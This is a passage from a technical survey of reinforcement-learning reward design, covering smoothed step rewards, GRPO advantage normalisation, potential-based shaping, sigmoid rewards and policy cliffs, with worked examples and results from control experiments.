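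Every action leads back to the same state, so the correct Q is constant outside the band and higher by 1 inside it. The value outside the band is the discounted future reward of the current policy. With a discount of 0.99 and an episode that never ends, this is 0 if the policy misses the band and 99 if it hits. Once the policy succeeds, the critic has to distinguish 99 from 100, so an error of 1 per cent is as large as the bonus. Any slope in the critic's output away from the two edges of the band comes from the fitting.

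Their remedy, Soft DPG, replaces the critic's slope with an average of the critic's values at noisy actions and uses the same noise in the critic's target. In their experiments, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the program uses 50 draws.

Suppose the band is 0.1 wide and the policy outputs 0. The true Q has a slope of zero there, so any gradient DDPG gets comes from the critic's fitting errors. With Soft DPG's noise, about one draw in 108 lands in the band, and the average value has a slope of 0.11 towards it. About 37 per cent of sets of 50 draws include at least one that lands in the band. Averaging over the draws also cancels most of the critic's fine ripples.

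Na and Lee note in their appendix that noise in the target leaves the reward for the current action unsmoothed. In the one-state example, the noise therefore changes only the height of the floor, and the critic still has to fit two jumps. Even so, their plot shows a better-formed critic for Soft DPG, perhaps because the targets were steadier or the policy tried different actions. TD3 also adds noise to its targets, but Matheron and colleagues argue that it can fall into the same deadlock as DDPG because its policy follows the critic's slope.

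Na and Lee's bound on the error from smoothing assumes a Lipschitz reward, one that changes at a rate of at most L as the action changes, so like the bound of Montenegro and colleagues, it does not cover a true step. In the one-state example, the bound on the gap between a policy's original and smoothed values is the noise level times L, divided by 1 minus the discount. If a ramp 0.001 wide replaces the step, L is 1,000 and the bound is 20,000, although no value in the example can exceed 100. The bound is informative only if the noise is narrower than the ramp, and noise that narrow would not help a policy far from the ramp.

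The actual gap can be large too, because noise flattens narrow peaks. With a band 0.1 wide, a policy that outputs exactly 0.5 is worth 100 without noise but only about 20 with noise of 0.2. Na and Lee's appendix derives their update as the ordinary policy gradient of a normal policy with fixed noise. The practical differences are that Soft DPG can reuse stored data and deploys the policy without the noise. The results on Ant fit this equivalence, with performance collapsing at a noise level of 0.001, peaking at 0.2 and falling again at 0.5.

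### Pass/fail rewards in GRPO

GRPO has no critic to misfit a jump. It turns a pass/fail reward into advantages with arithmetic that Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out in full. If a share p of a group's answers is right, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The advantages are therefore

- right answer: (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)
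- wrong answer: −p/√(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p)).

A rare success therefore gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure a large negative one. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate that, leaving aside clipping and other refinements, the whole group's update is its standard deviation times the difference between the average log-probability gradient of the right answers and that of the wrong ones. If one number sets the success probability through a sigmoid, this difference is always 1, so the update equals the standard deviation.

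| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Group's update | Update without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

A lone success has an advantage of 3.87, but its group's update is only half as large as that of an evenly split group. Without dividing by the standard deviation, it would be less than a quarter as large, so the division shifts training towards very hard and very easy questions.

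The division also changes what GRPO maximises. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows that, with large groups, GRPO maximises the arcsine of the square root of the success rate instead of the rate itself. A one-point gain in success rate then counts five times as much at 1 per cent as at 50 per cent. Bay and Yearick saw the effect in a simulation of 6,000 questions, each controlled by its own single number. After 150 updates with groups of eight, the hardest quarter of the questions had an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. The simulation doesn't model how progress on one question can help or harm another when they share a network, as real questions do.

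In a real network, each answer's gradient also has a random part unrelated to whether the answer is correct. The squares of a group's advantages add up to the group's size unless every reward is the same. So if the random parts are independent and similar in size, they add about the same amount of noise to the update from every mixed group, whether it has one success or eight. A group with a single success has the usual amount of noise but a weaker signal, and a group with no successes produces no signal or noise.

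Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) recorded erratic updates of this kind in *ReDit*. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, on school mathematics with GRPO, the gradient's length sometimes fell below 0.01 and sometimes exceeded 5. They attribute the low values to groups whose answers all receive the same reward and the spikes to the large advantages of newly successful answers, and they propose adding random noise to the rewards. The first explanation follows from the arithmetic. The second is incomplete, because a large advantage for one answer doesn't by itself produce a large update for the group. The answer's own gradient must also be unusually large, which is plausible for improbable text.

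### Groups that all pass or all fail

If all G answers in a group succeed or all fail, they get the same reward and every advantage is zero. With a success rate of p, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. At a success rate of 1 per cent, 85 per cent of groups of 16 contain no success, as do 53 per cent of groups of 64.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rates of the language model Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts at each. They estimate that 44 per cent of groups of eight would be unanimous, 32 per cent of groups of 16 and 17 per cent of groups of 64. They call 11 per cent of the problems irreducible because the model got them either always right or always wrong. That term is too strong, because a problem with a true success rate of 1 per cent has about an even chance of showing no success in 64 attempts.

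Unanimous success becomes common as the model improves. It is less worrying than unanimous failure, but it leaves fewer useful questions in each batch. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses both with dynamic sampling, which draws 16 answers for each question, discards the question if all are right or all are wrong, and continues with new questions until the batch is full. A system that already had several other improvements scored 42 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, before dynamic sampling was added and 50 afterwards.

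Resampling keeps the batch full, but the model learns nothing from the discarded questions. At a success rate of 1 per cent, a question yields a mixed group about once in seven tries, or about once every 108 answers. Yu, Zhang and colleagues argue that the extra sampling need not slow training much, because the longest answers usually determine how long generation takes. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, dynamic sampling was the fastest method per update but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

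Keeping only mixed groups also distorts the estimate of how hard a question is. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that this biases the advantages, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias. For example, if the true success rate is 1 per cent, a mixed group of 16 still has a success rate of at least 6.25 per cent. This makes a right answer look less unusual than it is, so its advantage is at most 3.87, whereas the true mean and standard deviation would give 9.95.

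Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, argue that dynamic sampling makes the model concentrate on avoiding wrong answers to hard questions. They calculate that, with groups of eight and a success rate of 10 per cent, dynamic sampling multiplies the average advantage of a wrong answer by 1.92 and leaves that of a right answer almost unchanged. The calculation is correct, but the interpretation goes too far. The average rises only because resampling discards wrong answers whose advantage was zero. Every advantage in the groups it keeps is the same as GRPO would have assigned. Their fix, doubling the advantage of right answers when fewer than half the group is right, improved average accuracy by about five points over several GRPO variants. That result supports giving rare successes more weight, whether or not dynamic sampling caused the problem.

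*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) instead keeps groups in which every answer is right and adds artificial zero-reward samples to them for comparison. Adding one zero to 16 right answers gives each of them an advantage of about 0.24 instead of 0. More zeros raise the advantage further, but according to the paper, a larger advantage doesn't lead to better performance.

### Small differences become full-sized advantages

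A graded reward can also create differences within unanimous groups. Suppose all 16 answers fail, but a grader gives one of them 0.41 for partial progress and the rest 0.40. The standard deviation is 0.0024, and dividing by it gives the slightly better answer an advantage of 3.87, the same as if it were the only correct answer in the group.

If the extra 0.01 reflects real progress, this normalisation supplies the feedback that the step reward lacked, but if it reflects a quirk of the grader, GRPO makes an ordinary-sized update in a meaningless direction. A pass/fail reward limits the amplification. In a group of 16 with both passes and failures, its standard deviation is between 0.24 and 0.5, so the division multiplies differences by between 2 and about 4. A graded reward has no such limit, because its standard deviation can be much smaller. Many programs add a small constant to the standard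 deviation, but a typical value of 0.0001 would reduce the advantage only from 3.87 to 3.72.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, where they trained models to recommend films from Reddit threads. One of their rewards for a title is the share of people in the thread who suggested it. If 40 people replied and only one list in the group contains a title that one of them named, that title gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named it. One run with this reward diverged after about 850 updates. Another run, on a different model and with an added control on list length, trained normally and did about as well as a pass/fail version. They therefore describe the inflation as a worst case rather than a typical outcome.

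Noise makes the worst case more likely. Suppose the real differences between answers have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the grader's random error has one of 0.03. Then 90 per cent of the variance in the rewards is error, and dividing by the standard deviation scales the rewards, error included, to a standard deviation of 1. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a fixed amount of grading error, the error in the gradient estimate has a lower bound inversely proportional to the reward variance. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports experiments consistent with this, in which removing the division improved results with a learned, noisy reward and made little difference with a sparse, noise-free one.

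Normalising advantages also magnifies consistent bias in the grader. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied image generators trained on scores that were nearly identical within each group. The scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark or oversaturated, depending on the scoring model. The researchers reduced the problem by replacing each score with the share of other images in the group that a comparison model judged worse. These win rates can spread the rewards out even when the images are practically the same, so the fix depends on the comparisons being more reliable than the scores.

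The division can distort a graded reward even when the reward has no noise or bias. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) studied models that predict the probability of uncertain events and receive as reward the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. On average, this reward is highest when the prediction equals the event's true probability. Suppose an event happens 80 per cent of the time and a group of predictions is close to 0.8. Raising a prediction slightly increases the reward by 1.25 per unit when the event happens and lowers it by 5 per unit when it doesn't. These effects cancel on average because the event happens four times as often as it doesn't. But GRPO scales the reward differences within a group to the same size in both cases, so the upward push is as strong as the downward one and comes four times as often, which makes the predictions overconfident. *Uncalibrated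 Reasoning* found that removing the division restored calibrated predictions.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch is a compromise that stops a group of near-ties from setting its own scale. Li and colleagues found that their graded reward kept improving with this method, but on a model with 2 billion weights, per-group division did better for both graded and pass/fail rewards. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to keep per-group division, which can speed up convergence when gradients are exact. The paper predicts this benefit when the remaining questions differ widely from one another. Because exact gradients contain no grading noise, the theory offers little guidance on rewards whose small differences are unreliable.

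## Theory: when a shaping term changes which behaviour is best

Even a perfect gradient leads to the wrong behaviour if the shaped reward is highest for something the designer did not want. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to prevent this by rewarding changes in a function of the state. Their method preserves the best behaviour but leaves any jump in the original reward. A designer can remove the jump by replacing the step bonus with a smooth curve, but this can change which behaviour is best.

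### Paying for steps towards a goal

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor, 10 steps from a goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise ends after 100 steps. Rewards are not discounted. To give the agent feedback on the way, the designer adds a reward of 0.1 for every step towards the goal.

Walking straight to the goal now earns 2, half of it from the ten steps. An agent that steps forward and back for the whole episode earns 5, because 50 of its steps are towards the goal and steps back carry no penalty. An agent that can keep track of time does better by going back and forth until it has just enough steps left to reach the goal at step 100. It takes 55 steps forward and 45 back, and earns 6.5. In a famous case of the same mistake, a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles.

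The designer can fix this by subtracting 0.1 from the reward for every step away from the goal. The extra reward is then the change in a potential, a number that the designer assigns to each state. Here the potential is −0.1 times the distance to the goal.

| Behaviour | Goal reward only | With 0.1 per forward step | With the change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 1 | 2 | 2 |
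| Step back and forth for 100 steps | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Step back and forth, then reach the goal at step 100 | 1 | 6.5 | 2 |

Adding the potential also preserves the tie between arriving early and arriving late, which earn the same return under the original reward when there is no discounting.

### Why the extra reward cancels out

Write Φ(s) for the potential of state s and γ for the discount factor. When the agent moves from s to s′, potential-based shaping adds

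F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted extra rewards are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general formula for an episode of N steps:

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

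The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because the starting state is fixed before it acts. If the final term is zero, shaping lowers the expected return of every policy from that state by the same amount. The best policy stays the best, and the gaps in expected return between policies don't change.

In an endless task with a discount factor below 1 and a bounded potential, the final term shrinks to zero by itself. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) present the theorem for tasks with finitely many states. Without discounting, the theorem also requires every policy to eventually reach an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave.

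Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any shaping reward without this form changes the optimal policy in at least one task, though not necessarily in every task. In the corridor, for example, a penalty of 0.01 per step is not potential-based, but walking straight to the goal is still optimal.

The discount factor in F must match the one used in training. If the designer leaves it out and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the potentials of intermediate states no longer cancel. In an endless task, this is equivalent, up to a constant, to adding a reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent receives 1 per cent of a state's potential for every step it spends there, which may be enough to make staying worthwhile.

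### The potential at the end of an episode

Most training episodes are finite, so the final term matters. After 100 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, it still has 37 per cent of its full weight.

Grześ gives an example in which shaping reverses the agent's choice. From a state with a potential of 0, the agent can move to either of two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 but has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the first state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, and almost any discount factor that a designer would choose is higher than that.

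The remedy is to count the potential as zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. A state where one episode stops can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Grześ had earlier proposed cancelling the shaping reward on the last step, but the return then depends on the potential of the second-to-last state instead of the last.

In the corridor, the rule raises the total for stepping back and forth from 0 to 1. The last step now adds 0.9 instead of subtracting 0.1, because the potential goes from −0.9 to zero. Walking straight still earns 2, so the gap between the two behaviours is 1, as it was without shaping.

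Programs that treat a time limit as an interruption are an exception. They add the critic's estimate of the return that would have followed. An accurate critic trained on shaped rewards already subtracts the potential of the last state, so the program should keep the ordinary potential there to cancel the subtraction.

### The same optimum, but different learning

Potential-based shaping can speed up or slow down learning even when it doesn't change which behaviour is best. The effect is easiest to see in Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the return for every state and action. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate towards the reward plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding shaping rewards leads to the same updates as adding the potential to the initial estimates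 instead. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess about how good each state is.

The ideal first guess would be the optimal value of each state, which Ng and colleagues proposed as a potential. With that potential, the best action always has a shaped reward of zero and every other action has less. Even so, Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that success depended on the agent's starting estimates. Their agent had to travel between opposite corners of a 25-by-25 grid, with a reward only at the goal. When all its estimates started at 1 or at −1, it did not converge within 100,000 training steps. Starting at 0 worked quickly but took longer to become stable, and starting 0.01 away from zero fixed this.

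If the estimates start too high, every action turns out worse than expected, so the agent has to try them all. But if they start too low, the first mediocre action it tries looks better than the untried ones, so the agent keeps repeating it. Müller and Kudenko compensate by adding a constant to the potential. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 1 lowers the reward for every ordinary step by 0.01. Because the potential must still be zero at the end, the constant lowers the reward for the final step by 1, which can initially discourage the agent from reaching any ending, including the goal.

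Discounting can also give the shaping reward for a small movement the wrong sign. In the corridor with a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stands still 10 steps from the goal gets 0.99 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.01 per step. If it could move by fractions of a step, slipping back by less than about a tenth of a step would also earn a positive reward. Müller and Kudenko show that every continuous potential has some version of this problem. With positive potentials, small improvements can earn a negative reward. The total over an episode is still correct, but early in training the agent may respond to the misleading immediate reward.

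A score-function method that weights each action by the whole return that follows it gains little from a potential. If the final potential is zero, the shaping rewards from time t onwards add up to −Φ(s_t), whatever the agent does next. The potential then acts only as a baseline, which does little for a policy that almost never succeeds. In the corridor, an agent that misses the goal gets a total of 1 whether it finishes one step away or ten. Keeping the final potential would reward the agent for finishing closer, but it can also change which policy is best.

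The potential is more useful when the algorithm evaluates an action using the rewards from a few steps and a critic's estimate of the rest, as PPO commonly does. If the critic has not yet learned that being closer is better, the potential supplies this information immediately. In GRPO with one total reward per answer, potential-based shaping has no effect. The shaping terms add up to minus the prompt's potential, which is the same for every answer in the group, so this sum disappears when the program subtracts the group's mean.

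Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* that a poorly designed potential can harm training. If the potential is high in a dead end, the agent will waste time there until it learns that the penalty for leaving is as large as the reward for entering.

### Smoothness does not protect the optimum

A potential can have a jump. For example, the robot arm's potential could be 1 when the hand is within 5 cm of the target and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the arm then earns 1 when the hand enters this zone and loses 1 when it leaves. This shaping reward can't change which policy is best if the designer handles the end of the episode correctly, but it is as abrupt as a step bonus.

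If the original reward has a jump, adding a smooth potential does not remove it. Suppose the designer keeps the step bonus and adds a potential equal to minus the distance. The arm now gets feedback before it crosses the 5 cm line, but its total reward still jumps there.

A smooth reward can also change the best policy. Suppose the corridor agent can stand still, and the designer raises the goal reward to 10 and adds a closeness reward at every step before the goal. The closeness reward rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal, so it is 0.9 one step away from the goal. An agent that waits there for 90 steps earns 81, while one that goes straight in earns 10 and ends the episode.

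A larger final bonus doesn't necessarily solve this, because an agent that can keep track of time can wait for 90 steps, enter the goal on the last one, and collect both the 81 and the bonus. A larger bonus can work when rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no time limit, waiting forever at 0.9 per step is worth 90, so a bonus above 90 makes it better to finish at once. With a bonus of 10, finishing at once is better only if waiting earns less than 0.1 per step.

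The problem comes from rewarding the agent for its position rather than for improvement. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws this distinction for a walking robot. Direct shaping adds the current value of a function to the reward at every step, while potential-based shaping rewards an increase in the same function. If closeness is the potential, moving one step nearer in the undiscounted corridor earns 0.1 once, and standing still earns nothing.

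Penalizing the agent for its distance from the goal can also prevent loitering, because every extra step then adds to the penalty. But if the episode can end in failure, the agent may do best by failing early. If the corridor had a pit next to the start, falling in at once might bring a smaller total penalty than the long walk to the goal.

### Replacing the step with a sigmoid

A sigmoid replaces the step itself. If h measures how far the agent is past the threshold, with negative values for falling short, Levy and Ermon replace the step with

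reward = 1/(1 + e^(−αh)),

where α sets the steepness. For the arm, h is 5 cm minus the distance to the target. As α grows, the curve approaches the step everywhere except exactly at the threshold, where it stays at 0.5.

Levy and Ermon also prove that there is a series of smooth rewards whose optimal policies approach the value of the optimal policy for the step. The proof covers tasks with no randomness and a single reward at the end. It uses smooth bumps, which equal 1 throughout the target region and fall to 0 just outside it, rather than sigmoids. It establishes that the final states get arbitrarily close to the target region, which is not quite enough, because the step gives no reward for a final state just outside the region. Requiring the bump to be below 1 everywhere outside the region fixes this. Whenever the agent can reach the region, only final states inside it then earn the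 maximum, so the best policies for such a bump are also best for the step, at any width.

A sigmoid never reaches its maximum, so it always gives more reward for going further past the threshold. With α = 1 per cm, the reward is 0.5 at the threshold, 0.73 one centimetre inside it and 0.88 two centimetres inside. This does no harm to the original goal if going further has no drawback. If it has one, the policy may accept it to gain a margin that the step bonus would not reward.

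Suppose the hand starts 8 cm from the target and each centimetre of movement carries a penalty of 0.1. With a step bonus of 1, the best policy moves the hand 3 cm and stops at the edge of the tolerance, 5 cm from the target. With a sigmoid bonus, the best policy stops the hand where moving another centimetre would increase the bonus by less than 0.1.

| Steepness α, per cm | Best final distance from the target |
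|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 cm (the hand doesn't move) |
| 0.5 | 3.1 cm |
| 1 | 2.9 cm |
| 5 | 4.2 cm |
| 20 | 4.7 cm |
| 100 | 4.9 cm |
| Step bonus | 5 cm |

When the steepness α is high, the extra margin is roughly ln(α/0.1)/α cm, which shrinks to zero as α grows. At α = 0.2, the slope never exceeds 0.05 per centimetre, so moving always loses more reward than it gains, and the best policy fails at the task. But an arm that starts far away needs a gentle curve to get useful feedback. At 30 cm, the sigmoid is 0.007 with α = 0.2 and about 10⁻¹¹ with α = 1.

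The sigmoid also rewards near misses. Suppose the arm can choose between two methods. The first always leaves the hand 6 cm from the target, so it always fails. The second puts the hand exactly on the target 20 per cent of the time and leaves it 30 cm away otherwise. With a step bonus, the second method is better because its average reward is 0.2, compared with 0 for the first. With a sigmoid at α = 1, the first method averages 0.27 and the second 0.20, so the method that always fails becomes optimal. The second method is optimal again when α is above about 1.4.

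Some extra margin may be useful because it protects the arm against small errors during use. Levy and Ermon trained their method on smoothed rewards in three of their four control tasks, measured performance with the original rewards and saw no harm from the smoothing. But in these tasks, the agent had little reason to give up success for a near miss. A designer who wants to reward near misses but not extra margin can use a tolerance function, which gives the full reward inside a band and tapers off outside it.

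Another option is to keep the step bonus and use the sigmoid as a potential. This preserves the best policy and gives a critic-based method some feedback before the threshold, but the reward still jumps at the threshold. The choice depends on whether the algorithm can learn despite the jump and how much it would matter if the best policy changed.

### A small change in reward can switch the best policy

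The best policy can change abruptly even when every reward is smooth. In the discounted version of the corridor, suppose entering the goal earns 10 and waiting beside it earns 0.099 per step. Waiting forever is worth 9.9, so the best policy enters the goal. If the designer raises the waiting reward by 0.002, to 0.101 per step, waiting forever is worth 10.1 and the best policy never enters the goal.

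*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses this kind of switch. If no reward changes by more than ε, the optimal value of any action changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), so values change gradually with the reward. In the waiting example this limit is 0.2, exactly how much the value of waiting rose. If each state has a single best action, and this remains true for all nearby rewards, the best policy also changes gradually. But if two or more actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make any one of them the only best action.

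The proof adds a small amount ε to the value of one tied action, then works backwards to a reward that produces those values. This reward differs from the original by at most ε(1 + γ) anywhere. Choosing at random among the tied actions does not avoid the switch. If five actions tie, each has a probability of 20 per cent, and a tiny advantage for one raises its probability in the optimal policy to 100 per cent.

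A policy cliff is a jump in the map from rewards to policies, while a step bonus is a jump in the reward itself. Xu assumes that rewards are continuous, but for language models this assumption doesn't exclude any reward function. A model has a finite set of tokens and a limited text length, so there is no gradual path between texts along which the reward could jump. Smoothing the reward therefore can't rule out a policy cliff.

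How often this matters depends on how common ties are. Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, give an example in which an agent moves along a line and its reward is c times its position. The agent should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative, so a small change in c affects the best policy only around c = 0. They expect such switches to be rare in most tasks. Xu argues that ties are common in language, where many answers can be equally good.

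A pass/fail reward creates many of these ties, because every success earns the same amount. A small additional term can then determine which successful policies are optimal. In Xu's example, a language model is rewarded only for correctness, so short and long correct answers are equally good. Adding even a tiny length penalty makes only the shortest correct answers optimal. This is useful if the designer wants short answers, but less so if the extra term reflects an accidental preference of the grader. A potential-based term cannot break ties, because it preserves the differences between policies, including differences of zero.

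Designers can make the switch less abrupt by rewarding randomness in the policy, which is called entropy regularisation. Xu proves that the best policy then changes gradually with the reward. The share of probability that moves between actions is at most the largest change in reward divided by 2τ(1 − γ), where τ is the weight on randomness and γ is the discount factor. For a single decision with τ = 0.1, changing the reward by 0.01 moves at most 5 per cent of the probability. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the limit for the same change is 500 per cent, which is no constraint because the share can never exceed 100 per cent. The added randomness also makes the policy keep choosing actions that are identifiably worse.

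Xu's results describe optimal policies, but a policy in training may take a long time to reach a new optimum. When two actions differ by only 0.001 in reward, an ordinary policy gradient pushes only weakly towards the better one. GRPO removes much of this delay because dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies small differences.

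## Experiments in simulated control

Researchers have often compared step rewards with smoother ones on simulated robots, but most comparisons also change how often the reward arrives, how large it is or when an episode ends. The results still help narrow down why step rewards can hinder learning. When the agent collected step rewards often, they did little harm, even to DDPG. Rare step rewards were hard to learn from unless the untrained policy sometimes earned them by chance. Smooth rewards usually sped up learning, but they did not always produce the best final policy.

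### Milestones in place of forward speed

Na and Lee compared DDPG with Soft DDPG, the neural-network version of Soft DPG, on seven standard control tasks. They trained both algorithms on each task's original reward and on a threshold reward they designed, for a million time steps with five random seeds. The table gives the average scores on the threshold rewards, with the standard deviation across seeds.

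| Task | Main source of reward | DDPG | Soft DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 50 at each of six distances | 191 ± 60 | 272 ± 6 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 to 3 per step, by speed band | 1,599 ± 350 | 1,698 ± 224 |
| Hopper | 5 for every 0.5 m forward | 15 ± 4 | 22 ± 9 |
| Walker2d | 2 for every 0.2 m forward | 12.5 ± 4 | 79.5 ± 47 |
| Humanoid | 3 per step for standing almost still, 20 after six fast steps in a row | 580 ± 321 | 144 ± 15 |
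| Inverted Pendulum | 10 per step within 0.02 radians of upright | 10,275 ± 54 | 10,383 ± 3 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 20, 5, 1 or 0 per step, by angle | 14,679 ± 4,693 | 19,284 ± 58 |

Soft DDPG scored higher than DDPG on six of the seven threshold rewards but on only two of the seven original ones. This roughly matches Na and Lee's theory that smoothing should help when the reward has jumps and add needless error when it doesn't. The clearest case is Walker2d, a two-legged walker. On the original reward, DDPG scored 2,218 and Soft DDPG 1,650. The threshold reward amounts to 10 per metre, given in jumps, and on it Soft DDPG's score corresponds to at most 8 metres and DDPG's to little more than one.

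Other tasks fit the theory less well. The gains on HalfCheetah and Hopper are small compared with the variation between seeds. On Ant, Soft DDPG also led on the original reward, by 3,742 to 1,704, so its advantage there does not depend on jumps in the reward.

Na and Lee removed the original reward terms from the other tasks, as they had on Ant, so the feedback became rarer as well as less smooth. For example, the walker gets only a very small survival reward until it has moved 20 cm. Soft DDPG may simply have coped better with rare feedback. Replacing each milestone with a steep ramp would help separate the two effects.

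The pendulum tasks are good evidence that a jump in the reward is not enough on its own to make learning fail. In Inverted Pendulum, the reward jumps from 0 to 10 when the pole comes within about one degree of upright. A policy can earn at most 10,400 in 1,000 steps, including two one-off bonuses for survival. DDPG averaged 10,275, so it learned to keep the pole within this band almost all the time.

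The double pendulum result is more surprising. Scores under different rewards aren't directly comparable, but here they can be used to estimate how long the poles stayed up. The original reward pays about 10 for every step before the poles fall, so DDPG's score of 280 means that they fell after about 30 steps. The threshold reward pays at most 20 per step plus 1,000 in survival bonuses, so DDPG's score of 14,679 means that they stayed up for an average of at least 680 steps. DDPG therefore balanced the poles more than 20 times as long when it trained on the threshold reward, which has jumps, as when it trained on the original.

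Soft DDPG shows a similar reversal on HalfCheetah. Its score on the banded reward implies an average speed above 2.4 metres per second, assuming the robot rarely ran backwards. Its score of 189 on the original reward, which is forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, implies an average speed below 0.8. The rewards also differ in size and in their penalties, so neither result shows that jumps in the reward help. But both are hard to reconcile with the idea that replacing a smooth reward with a stepped one generally makes learning worse.

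Soft DDPG's poor result on Humanoid, a simulated human body, probably has little to do with thresholds either, since it also scored lower on the original reward, 438 to 2,496. Na and Lee chose their noise level of 0.2 on Ant and used it for every task. It may be too large for Humanoid, whose torques normally range only from −0.4 to 0.4. The threshold version is also a poor test of walking, because it gives a reward of 3 per step for standing almost still and nothing for forward speeds between 0.12 and 1.6. DDPG's score of 580 equals the reward for standing for about 190 steps.

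Na and Lee tested four more tasks, including a version of Mountain Car in which bonuses for intermediate steps can inflate the score. The car gets a reward of 10 when it first backs up the left slope, 20 when it first gets part of the way up the right one and 100 at the goal, minus 0.01 per step. If it collects the first two bonuses but never reaches the goal, it scores about 20 over a full-length episode. Soft DDPG averaged 19.4 and DDPG 15.1. Soft DDPG collected the intermediate bonuses more reliably, but neither algorithm can have reached the goal more than occasionally.

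### Cliffs without a step in the reward

Performance can also collapse during training when the reward has no threshold. In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause by plotting reward surfaces, which show how a policy's average return changes with its weights. A network has too many weights to plot them all, so they started from a trained PPO policy and changed its weights along two random directions. They scaled each direction to the size of the network's existing weights, because the same shift matters more when the weights are small. Then they ran a grid of altered policies, usually 31 by 31, for at least 200,000 time steps each and plotted each one's average return as a height.

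In a study of 27 common environments, the reward surfaces for easy control tasks had broad, smooth hills. Those for Atari games with sparse rewards were often flat, very noisy or both. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must complete long sequences of moves before scoring, the standard deviation of the return averaged more than five times its mean. The theory predicts flat regions where a policy almost never succeeds.

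Training follows the gradient, so measuring the return along random directions reveals little about it. Sullivan and colleagues therefore estimated the gradient from a million time steps at various points in training and measured the return along that direction. In almost every environment, they sometimes found a cliff, where the return stayed level or rose for a short distance and then dropped sharply. In later tests, they counted a drop as a cliff only if the return fell by at least half within a distance of 0.04 and the fall covered at least a quarter of the range of returns in that environment.

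Cliffs appeared in environments with frequent rewards, such as the video game Pong and the simulated walker Ant. The most extreme were in CartPole and Inverted Double Pendulum, both fairly easy tasks. CartPole gives a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls too far, but a small change in the weights can make the pole fall early and end the episode. Wang and colleagues found similar roughness in their simulated hopper, where the reward was a smooth penalty. Smoothing a step bonus cannot remove a cliff that comes from the robot's movement or from the rule that ends the episode.

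To check that the cliffs affected training, Sullivan and colleagues took 12 saved policies next to cliffs and 12 others. They trained each for another 2,048 time steps with PPO or with A2C, a score-function method with a critic but no clipping. They repeated this ten times per policy and measured the return over 1,000 episodes before and after the extra training.

A2C's return fell by 0.3 to 8.5 per cent next to cliffs in all eight combinations of learning rate and batch size. Away from cliffs, it rose in seven of the eight. In one typical setting, it fell by 7.0 per cent next to cliffs and rose by 4.4 per cent elsewhere. The cliffs were therefore not just an artefact of the plots.

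The evidence that PPO avoids cliffs is weaker. Its return changed by at most 0.2 per cent next to cliffs and at most 0.4 per cent elsewhere, so it may have avoided the drops only because it hardly changed the policies' performance. Sullivan and colleagues did not identify which part of PPO was responsible for the difference, and they deliberately used some unsuitable settings so that the updates would reach the cliffs. Their test shows that cliffs can harm an unclipped method, but not how often they harm a well-tuned one.

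### Switching from sparse to dense rewards

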